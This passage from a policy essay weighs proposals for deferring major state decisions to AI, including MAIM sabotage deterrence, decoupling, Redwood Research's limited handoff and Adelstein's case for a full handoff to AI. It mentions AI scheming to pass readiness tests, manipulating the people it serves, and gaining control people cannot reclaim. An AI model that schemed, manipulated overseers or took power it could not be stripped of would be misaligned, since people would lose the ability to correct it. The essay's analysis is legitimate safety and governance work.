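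If A shares Dai's fears, suspending its own obligations and letting its AI decide would put A at risk as well as B. In a prisoner's dilemma, A punishes B by ending a sacrifice that benefited B, but here A was also waiting for its own sake. A would do better to suspend obligations it can easily resume. For example, it could close some of its sites to B's inspectors, or let officials hear AI recommendations while people continued to make the decisions.

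### Threatening sabotage

Some researchers expect states to skip most of these steps if a rival seems close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM the rivals act first.

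States could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model during training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that in extreme cases they could destroy data centres or the supply chains for AI chips. It also suggests that a regime of such attacks may arise by default.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI projects are easy targets. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. A state could protect its project better, but this would take time and money from research. They also think deterrence could lead to cooperation, because rivals who can already damage each other's projects have a reason to agree on inspections.

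#### What the critics say

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain clearly where it is. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threat must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

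The red line is the main difficulty. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems build their successors without people. But AI speeds up research a little more with each release, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. By the time it had clearly crossed, its rivals might have very little time to react.

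Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

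Sabotage also might not work. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier copy. In war games that the essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. A state that believes it is racing for its survival may accept a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which would carry a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would still have to spend resources on protection, and that its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions to the others.

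In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead to justify sabotage, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

MAIM is also prone to false alarms. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence. Analysts could also miss a real breakthrough, because a better algorithm could produce one without any visible new buildings. Each side knows that the other may misjudge it and attack, so each has a reason to attack first.

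Even MAIM's supporters don't expect it to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect it to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If a dangerous project eventually needs only a small building, saboteurs will have trouble finding it.

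### The temptation to strike first

A state might attack because it fears what a rival could do with advanced AI, whether or not an agreement forbids the rival's project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the fear of retaliation, which restrains nuclear powers, may not help here. Let *V* be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of striking. The strike breaks even when

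*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 122. If the chance is 10%, the gain has to exceed 9,100. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore keep the peace by making *π*, the chance that a strike succeeds, small.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't retaliate. If the leader controls its AI, it dominates the follower in every area, and if it loses control, the disaster harms the follower too. Holding back doesn't protect the follower from either outcome, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster does little to make it wait.

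It is much less certain that real governments would start a war over this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

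A false belief could be enough to start such a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will make this kind of dominance possible, but adversaries may fear it anyway. Their fear depends on how likely they think it is that dominance is possible, that the United States is on course to achieve it, and that it would then use it against them. If they put these chances at 50%, 50% and 80%, the overall danger they see is 20%. If American promises lower the last figure to 40%, the danger falls to 10%, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

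Promises of this kind are hard to keep believable for two reasons. First, a state that becomes much more powerful may no longer care about the penalties that once restrained it. If A deposits $1 trillion that it will lose by breaking its word, the deposit won't restrain it once it could gain $50 trillion by breaking it. Second, leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy might help when leaders change by letting each new government renew the old assurances, but they don't expect it to be enough by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and think states can't trust a rival that has superintelligence to itself.

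### Deterring a government that follows its AI's advice

All these proposals target large AI projects. If B instead kept to every limit on training but its ministers did whatever an existing AI advised, a threat of sabotage would not meet most of MIRI's conditions.

A couldn't tell when the red line had been crossed. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that no similar trace is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, and there is even less to detect when a cabinet stops disagreeing with its AI. A couldn't state the line clearly either. According to the same article, promises to keep "humans in the loop" rarely specify whether they also cover warnings and recommendations.

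A would also have nothing useful to destroy. If B's AI can run on a handful of chips, B could replace them within days, and it would still have the advice it had already received. Few governments would believe that A would bomb a nuclear power because B's ministers had become too agreeable. A could threaten wider punishment, such as a trade embargo, but only one in 17 flagged ministries is guilty, so A would mostly be punishing innocent governments.

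A can deal with binding commitments better by making sure that B gains nothing from them. In the earlier bargaining example, A gave in to B's demand for 80 points because yielding left A with 20 points, while fighting would have left it with 10. Suppose three other states promise A support worth 15 points if it refuses. Refusing is now worth 25 points, so A will refuse. B can then expect only 10 points from its commitment, compared with 50 from ordinary bargaining, so it has no reason to make it.

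This approach doesn't require anyone to attack a data centre or know a minister's private intentions, because B can profit from its commitment only by announcing it. The main weakness is that the allies may prefer not to pay when the time comes, though they could deposit the support in advance. The approach also wouldn't help if B had bound itself without considering how A would respond. Both sides would then have to live with a device that might start a war.

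There is no equivalent for grand strategy or the moral status of AI systems. A can give B good reasons to keep people in charge, but it can't credibly threaten to punish a government for taking advice.

### Waiting for human enhancement

How long a deferral must last depends on what ends it. If it ends when enhanced people can judge the hard questions, someone must first develop the enhancement, and in most versions the enhanced people must then grow up.

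Embryo selection is the closest to practical use. Some American companies already offer couples who use in vitro fertilisation a prediction of each embryo's intelligence, but the gains are small. If a test could predict a tenth of the variation in IQ scores across the population, and half of that occurred between siblings, the best of five embryos would average about four points above the couple's other possible children. Picking from 500 embryos would raise the gain only to about ten points.

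A couple can't produce 500 embryos today, but might be able to if laboratories could grow eggs from ordinary cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi of the University of Osaka, a leader in this research, said in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making viable human sex cells. Doctors would still have to establish that children conceived from these cells were healthy.

**Germline editing** changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had targeted a single gene, whereas thousands of variants influence intelligence, most of them very slightly, and researchers are unsure which ones cause the difference. In May 2025 several professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for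 a ten-year moratorium on using such editing to create children.

**Brain interfaces** would avoid the wait for a new generation because adults could use them. Surgeons have implanted them in small numbers of paralysed people, who can move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. These devices restore lost abilities, but none has been shown to make a healthy person better at reasoning, and it isn't clear what signal an implant would need to send to improve someone's grasp of decision theory.

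If editing becomes acceptable when the proposed moratorium would end, and someone conceives the first enhanced child in 2035, that child would turn 25 in about 2061, 35 years from now. That date is optimistic because it assumes that the first attempt works and that a 25-year-old is ready to judge such questions. AI could speed up the laboratory work, but not the child's development. If each generation gained only a few points, the wait might last several generations.

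The 35 years fit within the "potentially decades" that Scher and colleagues have in mind for their halt. They are much longer than the roughly ten years Christiano pictured for human deliberation, and he wasn't sure even ten was realistic. A ten-year deferral that began now would end at about the time the child was born.

### The chance that everyone keeps waiting

If five parties join and each has a 2% chance of defecting in any year, the probability that all five comply for 20 years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If each party's yearly chance is 0.2%, the probability is 82%.

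| Length of the deferral | All five comply at 2% a year | All five comply at 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 36% | 90% |
| 20 years | 13% | 82% |
| 35 years | 3% | 70% |
| 50 years | 0.6% | 61% |

Even if each government is 98% likely to keep its word in any given year, five of them would almost certainly fail to wait for the child in the example. Having fewer parties improves the odds. If only A and B had to comply, each with a 2% annual risk of breach, the agreement would have a 45% chance of lasting 20 years.

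The table assumes that the parties defect independently and that one defection ends the agreement. In practice, a single shock, such as a war or a sudden advance in AI, might lead several parties to defect at once. For the same average defection rate, this makes an unbroken run more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes the failures worse. Defections may also be reversible. If the other parties could bring back four out of five defectors before abandoning the agreement themselves, the rate of fatal defections would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 13% to 67%. This is the best argument for graduated responses, since a party can't return to an agreement that its rivals have already abandoned.

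Past treaties give some idea of how long such an agreement could last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, both between Washington and Moscow, each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer, and in its first 55 years only one member, North Korea, announced that it was leaving. But most members never seriously wanted nuclear weapons, so their staying is weak evidence of how a government that expects to gain from defecting would behave.

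The yearly chance of defection would probably also rise. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a ban on deploying AI would get harder to sustain as research continued, because the unused systems would be increasingly tempting. Decision deferral has the same problem, since the advice A's officials had to ignore would get better every year. If each of five parties started with a 0.2% yearly chance of defecting and that rate doubled every five years, the agreement would have a 47% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82% at a constant rate. Its chance of lasting 25 years would be 21%.

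Sterri and Skjelbred think a lasting ban needs either continued political urgency or a moral consensus that advanced AI is deeply dangerous. They doubt that accidents can supply the urgency, because companies would describe a small one as a fixable glitch, and a large one might come too late. They suggest that mass unemployment could instead turn labour movements against frontier AI research. This might help a capability deferral, but workers who had lost their jobs would have little obvious reason to care whether an AI or a parliament settled the state's policy on commitments, unless they thought people would treat them better than an AI would.

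### Whether a long deferral would do its own damage

Even if A and B could keep an agreement going for 35 years, some people think they shouldn't.

#### A government that never lets go

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection in 2021. He argued that societies constantly make changes that nobody can reverse in practice, because many small choices add up. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few catastrophes, and the body in charge would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the arrangement required broad agreement, a small group could keep it in place forever.

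This is a strong objection to stopping all irreversible change. The deferral considered here covers only a short list of decisions, and people could still change their technology, customs and laws in other ways. Hanson allowed that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the list would need more enforcement over time. At first, perhaps only two states have AI good enough to matter, and an agreement between them, like an arms treaty, would not amount to a world government. Once fifty states have it, the parties must either police all of them or accept that some won't wait.

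His point about vetoes applies to the sample clause on binding threats. That clause ends only when at least eight of each side's ten panel members agree, so three members on either side could keep it in force forever. The drafters could reverse the rule, so that the clause lapses every 20 years unless both parties renew it. B could then end it alone by refusing to renew, which is what A wanted to prevent. The drafters might compromise by requiring more support at each renewal, so that a deferral becomes harder to continue the longer it has lasted.

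#### Thinking without competition

Dai's worry that reasoning may decay without competition rests partly on history. He argues that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others or became richer. People also think and argue partly to win status, jobs and allies. If AI systems do all the competing, it is unclear what would motivate people to argue well. New technology can also damage standards of reasoning unintentionally, as Dai thinks cable news and social media already have.

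Christiano replied that violence and insecure property seem essential to many cases of decline, and that a successful deferral would reduce both. He also thought societies could keep some safe forms of competition, such as competing to be a good place to live. He added that people who wanted to stay honest could ask which of their choices would make them lose to others, and whether they still endorsed those choices.

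The decline is less of a threat under a decision deferral than under a general pause, because A and B would still compete in trade, science and much else. But a country could become excellent at making chips while its moral philosophy got worse. A and B could detect some of this decline by tracking how well their citizens forecast events and how readily they admit errors that others can check. If these measures got worse over ten years, there would be little reason to expect better judgement on questions that nobody can check, and the case for waiting another ten years would be weaker.

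#### A race to enhance people

Enhancement could become a race. If B has enhanced citizens ten years before A, B gains better scientists and negotiators, and its members of the panel may out-argue A's. Each government would then have a reason to cut short the safety trials, exposing children to risks they never agreed to. Governments might also select for loyalty, or for whatever a test can measure, instead of the judgement that the deferral was meant to allow time to develop.

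This race would at least be slow. A would have more than 20 years between the birth of B's first enhanced children and their arrival in senior posts, which is plenty of time to notice and respond. If each generation gained a few points, being ten years behind wouldn't be decisive. Brain interfaces would be more worrying if they ever worked, because a government could upgrade its existing officials within months.

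A and B could also remove much of the incentive by running the research jointly and sharing every method that proved safe. They would still have to agree on which traits to enhance and how fast to go. Christiano thinks people should make such changes slowly even when they could move faster, so that they can check at each stage that they still trust the direction. Going slowly would make the results more trustworthy, but A and B would have to keep the deferral going for even longer.

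## What to do if the deferral cannot be held

If A can't keep B to the deferral and can't safely wait alone, it has alternatives to copying B. It could let AI systems compete on its behalf while its people go on deliberating. It could hand most research and strategy to AI systems that people can still correct. Or it could deliberately give the largest decisions to an AI it has reason to think is wise.

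### Competing through AI while people deliberate

Rivals have always been able to compete first and think about their aims later, but competing changes people. A government that spends thirty years in an arms race may end up valuing whatever helped it compete. Under decoupling, which Christiano proposed in 2021, AI systems would earn the money, fight the wars and keep the population safe, while people took as long as they needed to decide on their aims. A pause is the special case in which people finish deliberating before the competition starts.

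A's people haven't chosen a final goal yet, so they can't give their AI one. They would instead tell it to gather resources useful for almost any goal and to keep those resources under their control. Christiano calls this flexible influence.

Christiano hopes that an AI with instructions this open-ended can still compete with a rival with precise goals. His reason comes from an idea in game theory called strategy stealing. In some symmetrical board games, an extra move never hurts, and mathematicians can prove that the second player has no guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

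The strategy-stealing assumption is the similar claim that an AI working for people could gain flexible influence over the long-run future for them by using any strategy that would gain influence for an AI with its own fixed goals. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. People could divide their share into 99 equal parts and use the rival's strategy with each. All hundred parts, including the rival's, would then have the same prospects, so on average people would keep 99%. By the same reasoning, if A starts level with B, it should stay roughly level however long its people take to decide.

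This requires AI that reliably does what people want and is about equally good at serving every aim they might settle on. If it is much better at making money than at keeping people in control of the money, aims that are easy to specify will advance at the expense of the rest.

Dai doubted that the assumption could hold for an AI that respects its user's present wishes, since a rival with a long-term goal can plan for centuries. Christiano answered that a user can have a present wish for lasting influence, and the AI can plan for that. This seems right for investments and factories. But if keeping its options open slows A's growth even slightly, the gap between A and B compounds. If A's resources grow by 10% a year and B's by 12%, B's share of their combined total rises from half to 59% in 20 years and 71% in 50.

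Copying also fails for binding commitments. If B binds itself to fight for 80 of the 100 points in the earlier bargaining example, A's AI could copy this and bind A to fight for 80 too. They would then fight and end up with 10 each. A state that binds itself also gives up its flexibility in that dispute. So decoupling works worst for the decision where A most needs a fallback.

#### How competition gets into the deliberation

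Even when A keeps its share of resources, B can interfere with what A's people decide to do with it. To deliberate well, people have to talk to others who have had different experiences and know better arguments, but these conversations also let each side mislead the other. If B's citizens use a cleverer AI to prepare for them, A's citizens have a reason to rely on one too, perhaps before they trust it.

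The two populations, A and B, could deliberate separately for a few decades, but either might turn hostile in the meantime, and when they met again the other would have trouble telling. Christiano had no clean solution and didn't expect complete decoupling to be possible. This problem is probably the most serious objection to his proposal, because A could keep all its resources and then spend them on aims that B's AI had talked A's people into.

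Competition also creates time pressure when the AI has to ask people what they want in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose B offers A a large territory if A gives votes to copies of both states' AI systems. Whether this would increase A's influence depends on whether those copies count as part of A, and A's people would have to decide that before the offer expired. The balance of power also keeps shifting, so B may no longer want a compromise it would have accepted a year earlier.

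Decoupling would also have political opponents. Limits on advertising and lobbying would protect deliberation, but people with a lot of money to spend on persuasion would lose out and would probably resist.

### A limited handoff that people can still correct

Redwood Research expects that refusing to defer to AI will become steadily less competitive, so it asks how to defer as safely as possible. It describes AI systems that would do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with dangers such as reckless rivals, and choose the strategy. These systems would still obey a chosen group of people, be honest with them, let them change the rules, and not manipulate them or let later systems do so.

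The first systems could be imperfectly wise, as long as they were good enough to use part of their effort to make themselves and their successors wiser and better aligned. Each generation would then hand over to a better one. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this would work the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to get into.

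A government could also hand over only part of the work to AI at first. If its AI was trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was good enough. This would probably be temporary, since human thinking would become a bottleneck.

Staying in the basin takes effort that a careless rival could spend on making its AI more capable. Nobody knows how much, but Redwood Research thinks it could be negligible, or ten times the effort that goes into capability. If progress depended only on effort, a careful developer that spent as much on safety as on capability would need twice its careless rival's total effort to keep pace. If safety took ten times as much work as capability, it would need eleven times the rival's effort. The AI systems might ease this pressure by giving rivals better safety methods.

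The main weakness of the process is its reliance on the AI to recognise an improvement in wisdom. When engineers improve a chess program, the new version beats the old one. If an AI adopts a new theory of when to make threats, no comparable test shows whether it has become wiser, and its successors may build on a mistake. People keep the right to correct the AI, but they would need to notice the mistake first.

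Redwood Research replies that human researchers would face the same difficulty. It names several who disagree a great deal about AI, including Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, but thinks their judgement would probably be good enough. This is a fair answer to anyone who would otherwise leave the work to today's researchers, but it is less convincing as a reply to Dai, who wants to wait because he doesn't think today's humans are good enough either.

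#### Delegating some decisions and keeping others

Handing over one kind of decision to an AI is much easier to justify than handing over all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models someone who must choose whether to delegate to an AI without knowing exactly what it believes or values. To be willing to delegate every decision, she must trust its expectations completely, and its values must be almost the same as hers. But she can reasonably delegate a particular kind of decision to a system that falls well short of this.

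In a version of one of their examples, an official can buy a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her AI can tell very well whether it will rain but is far too cautious in its estimates, so it says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. If the ticket costs 55, she would refuse it, whereas the AI would buy it only on wet days. At prices below 40 or above 60, they would make the same choice, so she never does worse by letting the AI decide. But she doesn't trust its numbers. If a ticket cost 90 and she heard the AI say 60%, she would want to buy because she would know it was going to rain, and the AI would refuse.

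The official can delegate because she has some idea of how the AI's forecasts relate to the weather. A government could learn the same about forecasts of supply shortages or election results, but it has no such record for judgements about when a threat is worth making. Herrmann and colleagues add that the owner of a more capable AI will face decisions she would never have faced without it, such as high-stakes negotiations between machines. A good record on earlier decisions may therefore be little evidence of how well the AI will handle these.

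#### AI that does philosophy as people would

Even a perfectly obedient AI has to work out what its orders mean in situations nobody foresaw. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that this is largely what philosophy is for. People have firm intuitions about honesty or harm in familiar cases, and philosophers try to extend them consistently to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith wants AI to do this in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct answer to, say, whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, though people still care how an AI would extend their values to the case.

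Carlsmith separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligent AI would know how people would extend their concept of manipulation, as it would know most other things about them, but it might still extend the concept differently. He therefore regards disposition as the main problem, although he would like AIs to have the ability early enough to help with safety research.

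Manipulation is Carlsmith's clearest example of a philosophical mistake that could be permanently disastrous. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people often couldn't just ask them where the line was, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might not be time. The question itself might also influence them, if the AI could predict that one wording would get a yes and another a no. Carlsmith would leave subjects such as the governance of space until safe AI systems could help with them, but he worries that manipulation can't wait, because those systems could manipulate the people they were helping.

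A reader replied that human evaluation isn't safe against an AI that is superhumanly good at earning approval. By the time people found that AI was better than them at almost everything except philosophy, the reader added, it might be too late to stop. The reader also asked whose philosophy the AI should follow, since traditions disagree so deeply that many of them must be wrong. Carlsmith compares this to asking whose wishes an aligned AI should follow, and leaves both questions open. For A and B, the disagreement among traditions means that two systems could each do excellent human-like philosophy, by the standards of the people who trained them, and still reach opposite conclusions about the same dispute.

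### What would show that a system is ready

Nobody can mark an AI's answer to the question of whether to make a binding threat, so a test of readiness has to measure something else and hope that it carries over. Redwood Research suggests several ways to do this:

- Developers could withhold a field's later findings from an AI and see whether it makes similar progress by itself. They could also ask it to reproduce conceptual research that its authors never published.
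- They could supervise training with varying amounts of care and measure how much the AI's behaviour worsens as supervision weakens. This might help them predict what it would do with no competent supervisor.
- They could give it a trial project a fifth as long as the real one. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than people could do several years' worth of human work in such a trial.

The problem is clearest in the last test, because if the project involves a lot of philosophy, people may need months or years to check the AI's work and may still disagree about whether it was any good. All these tests also depend on developers having already ruled out scheming, since a scheming AI would try to pass them.

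In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein describes two other methods. In the first, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best of these systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. In the second, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many systems that reason differently, for example in how much weight they give to intuition or simplicity. They would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers and put the uncheckable questions to those that did best.

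Adelstein says that either method might fail. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, so better reasoning wouldn't make them agree. The habits that work in physics might not work in ethics, where a good answer may depend on starting from the right intuitions. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. His interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that systems could evaluate their successors as well as the first method requires, according to the Forethought summary of their conversation.

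Adelstein hopes that agreement between different AI systems would be a sign of truth. Suppose three systems each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right rises to 77%. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same books, it stays at 60%. In philosophy, nobody knows how likely each system is to be right or how independent their errors are.

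These tests could therefore disqualify a system, but they couldn't establish that it was ready. If an AI changed its view of threats whenever someone reworded the question, A would have a good reason not to rely on it. If the AI passed every test, A would have better grounds for relying on it but would still be guessing.

The standard is also likely to fall under pressure. Redwood Research would have developers defer to AI once that looked better than the alternatives, which depends on how much time they have left. It says that with very little time, deferring might make sense as a last resort even if the AI is probably scheming. A government that fears its rival enough could use the same reasoning to accept almost any system.

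### Deliberate handoff to morally reflective AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further and argues for eventually letting AI make most high-stakes decisions, including those a deferral is meant to protect. He gives three main reasons. Developers can design AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution wasn't directed at making people good. AI will be more intelligent than humans, which matters for problems like dividing up space without a scramble that wastes most of it. It will also be faster, so it could respond to threats that develop too quickly for any human institution.

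The AI he has in mind would change its values in response to good moral arguments instead of locking in the moral views of the 21st century. Almost every society has later turned out to have done something terrible, and he thinks ours may be doing something terrible to wild animals and could do the same to digital minds.

His argument depends heavily on how bad he expects human control to be. He guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steered by any moral theory would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. The unsteered future, which he expects without a handoff, would then have less than 1% of the best future's value. On those figures, even a handoff with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be at least five times as good as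 no handoff.

By contrast, Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose about a fifth of the future's value. If he is right, the same gamble would give up most of what people could expect to achieve by themselves. The two men weren't estimating exactly the same thing, and neither has much evidence, but the choice between handoff and human control depends largely on guesses like these.

#### Taking decisions away from people

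Adelstein answers the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that digital minds may eventually vastly outnumber people, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings. He suggests that the best way to hand off power might be to give digital minds political rights. People could keep the solar system and run it as they liked, while AI decided what to do with everything beyond it. He also thinks it plausible that good decisions matter more than who makes them, and notes that voters already leave most decisions to representatives.

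The argument about numbers assumes that digital minds can have interests and deserve votes. Their moral status is one of the questions a deferral would leave open, and giving them a permanent majority would settle it. If they turned out to feel nothing, people would have given machines control of the future for the sake of interests that didn't exist. But waiting might harm a vast number of digital minds if they do feel.

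#### Whether people could take the power back

Adelstein replies that human control can be irreversible too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. If a handoff happens early, he would include a legal way for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. He would also train the AI to be wary of locking anything in.

A legal right to take back power is useful only if people can still use it. After thirty years, few officials might know how to govern without AI, and the AI might have persuaded everyone, perhaps correctly, that taking back control was unwise. In the Forethought conversation, Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed whether people should instead make the handoff permanent. This would prevent voters from unwisely removing a good AI, but they would also be unable to remove a bad one.

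Adelstein also responds to a less drastic alternative, in which people make the decisions but take AI advice. He accepts this as a temporary stage, but compares keeping it in the long run to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also expects people to ignore the moral advice they most need, because following it would mean changing things they don't want to change. This objection is more persuasive than the chess comparison, because Carlsen's results prove that he plays better than a beginner, and no such results exist for moral philosophy.

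#### Dai's worries

Dai fears that a well-meaning AI could mislead people by accident. This could happen in one of Adelstein's tests, which is to ask professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. A very persuasive AI might do well in such a survey even if its philosophy was bad. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

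Dai also pointed out that different AI systems may give very different answers to different people. He asked whether anyone knew what Grok, the AI made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was telling Musk about philosophy. If the presidents of A and B each consult a system that their own country trained, both may conclude that careful moral reflection supports their side. Each would then see the other's refusal to compromise as a moral error, which might make a settlement harder to reach than if both were only pursuing their interests.

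Adelstein's proposal for protecting against power grabs offers a partial answer. Governments could hand off only when the leading AI models all agreed on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. If A and B each included the other's models, this might also prevent the conflict Dai's question suggests. But B could refuse to include A's models, and two systems that agreed might both be repeating the same persuasive mistake.

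### A commitment due within a month

An example shows how these fallbacks differ. Suppose B will finish a device in a month that commits B to fight rather than accept less than 80 of the 100 points. If A does nothing, it will give in and get 20. A could instead commit first to fight rather than accept less than 60, and hope that B abandons its device. If B doesn't, they fight.

The worse a fight would be, the more likely B must be to back down before this is worth trying. If fighting leaves A with 10 points, as in the earlier example, A gains on average when the chance that B backs down is above 20%. If A's people count a war as a loss of 200 points, the chance has to be above 85%. An AI might help to estimate the chance, but people should judge how bad a war would be, and they have a month to do it.

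Under decoupling, A wouldn't bind itself unless its people had decided that it should. Its AI would spend the month looking for allies, building reserves and trying to delay B. If that failed, A would lose 30 points compared with an ordinary even split, but it would still be free to act in the next dispute. But people would have no real separation from the competition, because B's deadline would set the pace of their debate.

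Under a limited handoff, an AI thinking 50 times faster than people could do about four years of thinking in the month. It might find something better than either option, such as a commitment that lapses after a year. This could persuade B to wait, and would give A's people a year to think instead of a month. But if the AI recommended a permanent commitment, officials would have a few weeks to check four years of reasoning. If they signed because they couldn't find a flaw, the AI would have made the decision. They could correct the AI afterwards, but this wouldn't switch off the device.

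A deliberate handoff would leave the whole choice to the AI. Adelstein first wants strong evidence that the AI is aligned, has stable preferences and has a good record on less important decisions, and A couldn't establish all that in a month. If A had established it years earlier, the AI might well refuse to bind A permanently, since Adelstein also requires the AI to be reluctant to lock things in. If A handed over the choice only because of B's deadline, it would be trusting an untested system with a decision about war.

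| Fallback | Who settles the commitment | What stays open | What closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | A's people, with not binding as the default | Whether A binds itself later, and what it wants its resources for | Probably A's claim to an even split in this dispute |
| Limited handoff | People formally, but perhaps the AI in practice | Replacing or correcting the AI | The commitment itself, if officials approve a permanent one |
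| Deliberate handoff | The AI | Later changes in the AI's values, and human control if the law lets people take it back | The people's say in this decision, and perhaps in all later ones |

In this case, A would probably do best to keep humans in control of the commitment and use AI to look for ways to gain time. A could lose 30 points by doing so, which a state can usually survive. But if giving in would destroy A, the freedom to choose later would be worth much less, and binding itself or relying on the AI might be the better gamble.

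### What a failed deferral could still save

Even if A and B give up on deferring most philosophical decisions, they could still agree to postpone a few acts that nobody could undo. Carlsmith notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. The worst mistakes are the ones that they can't later correct. A short list might include:

- installing a device that binds a state to use force and that no government can switch off quickly;
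- releasing an AI system whose values nobody can correct, or giving AI powers that people can't take back;
- launching spacecraft that copy themselves or claim other stars;
- creating vast numbers of AI systems that might be conscious, because nobody could undo their suffering and deleting them might itself be wrong.

This list is more likely to win wide support than the full deferral, because people who disagree about AI's judgement could all accept most of it. Decoupling depends on keeping options open. Redwood Research says AI could cause a catastrophe without seizing power, for example through hasty commitments or a failure to prevent the launch of "locust probes", spacecraft that would spread by consuming whatever they reached. Adelstein doesn't want anyone to lock in values prematurely, although he might object to limits on the number of digital minds if their lives would be good.

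The list would also restrict the parties much less. B could let its AI plan its economy, advise its generals and even choose its grand strategy without doing anything on the list. Most of the listed acts are definite events, so A wouldn't have to judge whether B's ministers were thinking for themselves.

A and B should put the list in a separate agreement, ideally while the main treaty is still working. If the list were a chapter of the main treaty, B's first breach of any other chapter would give A a reason to abandon the list too. With a separate agreement, A could respond to the breach by letting its own AI settle strategy too, and both would still be bound not to install the device.

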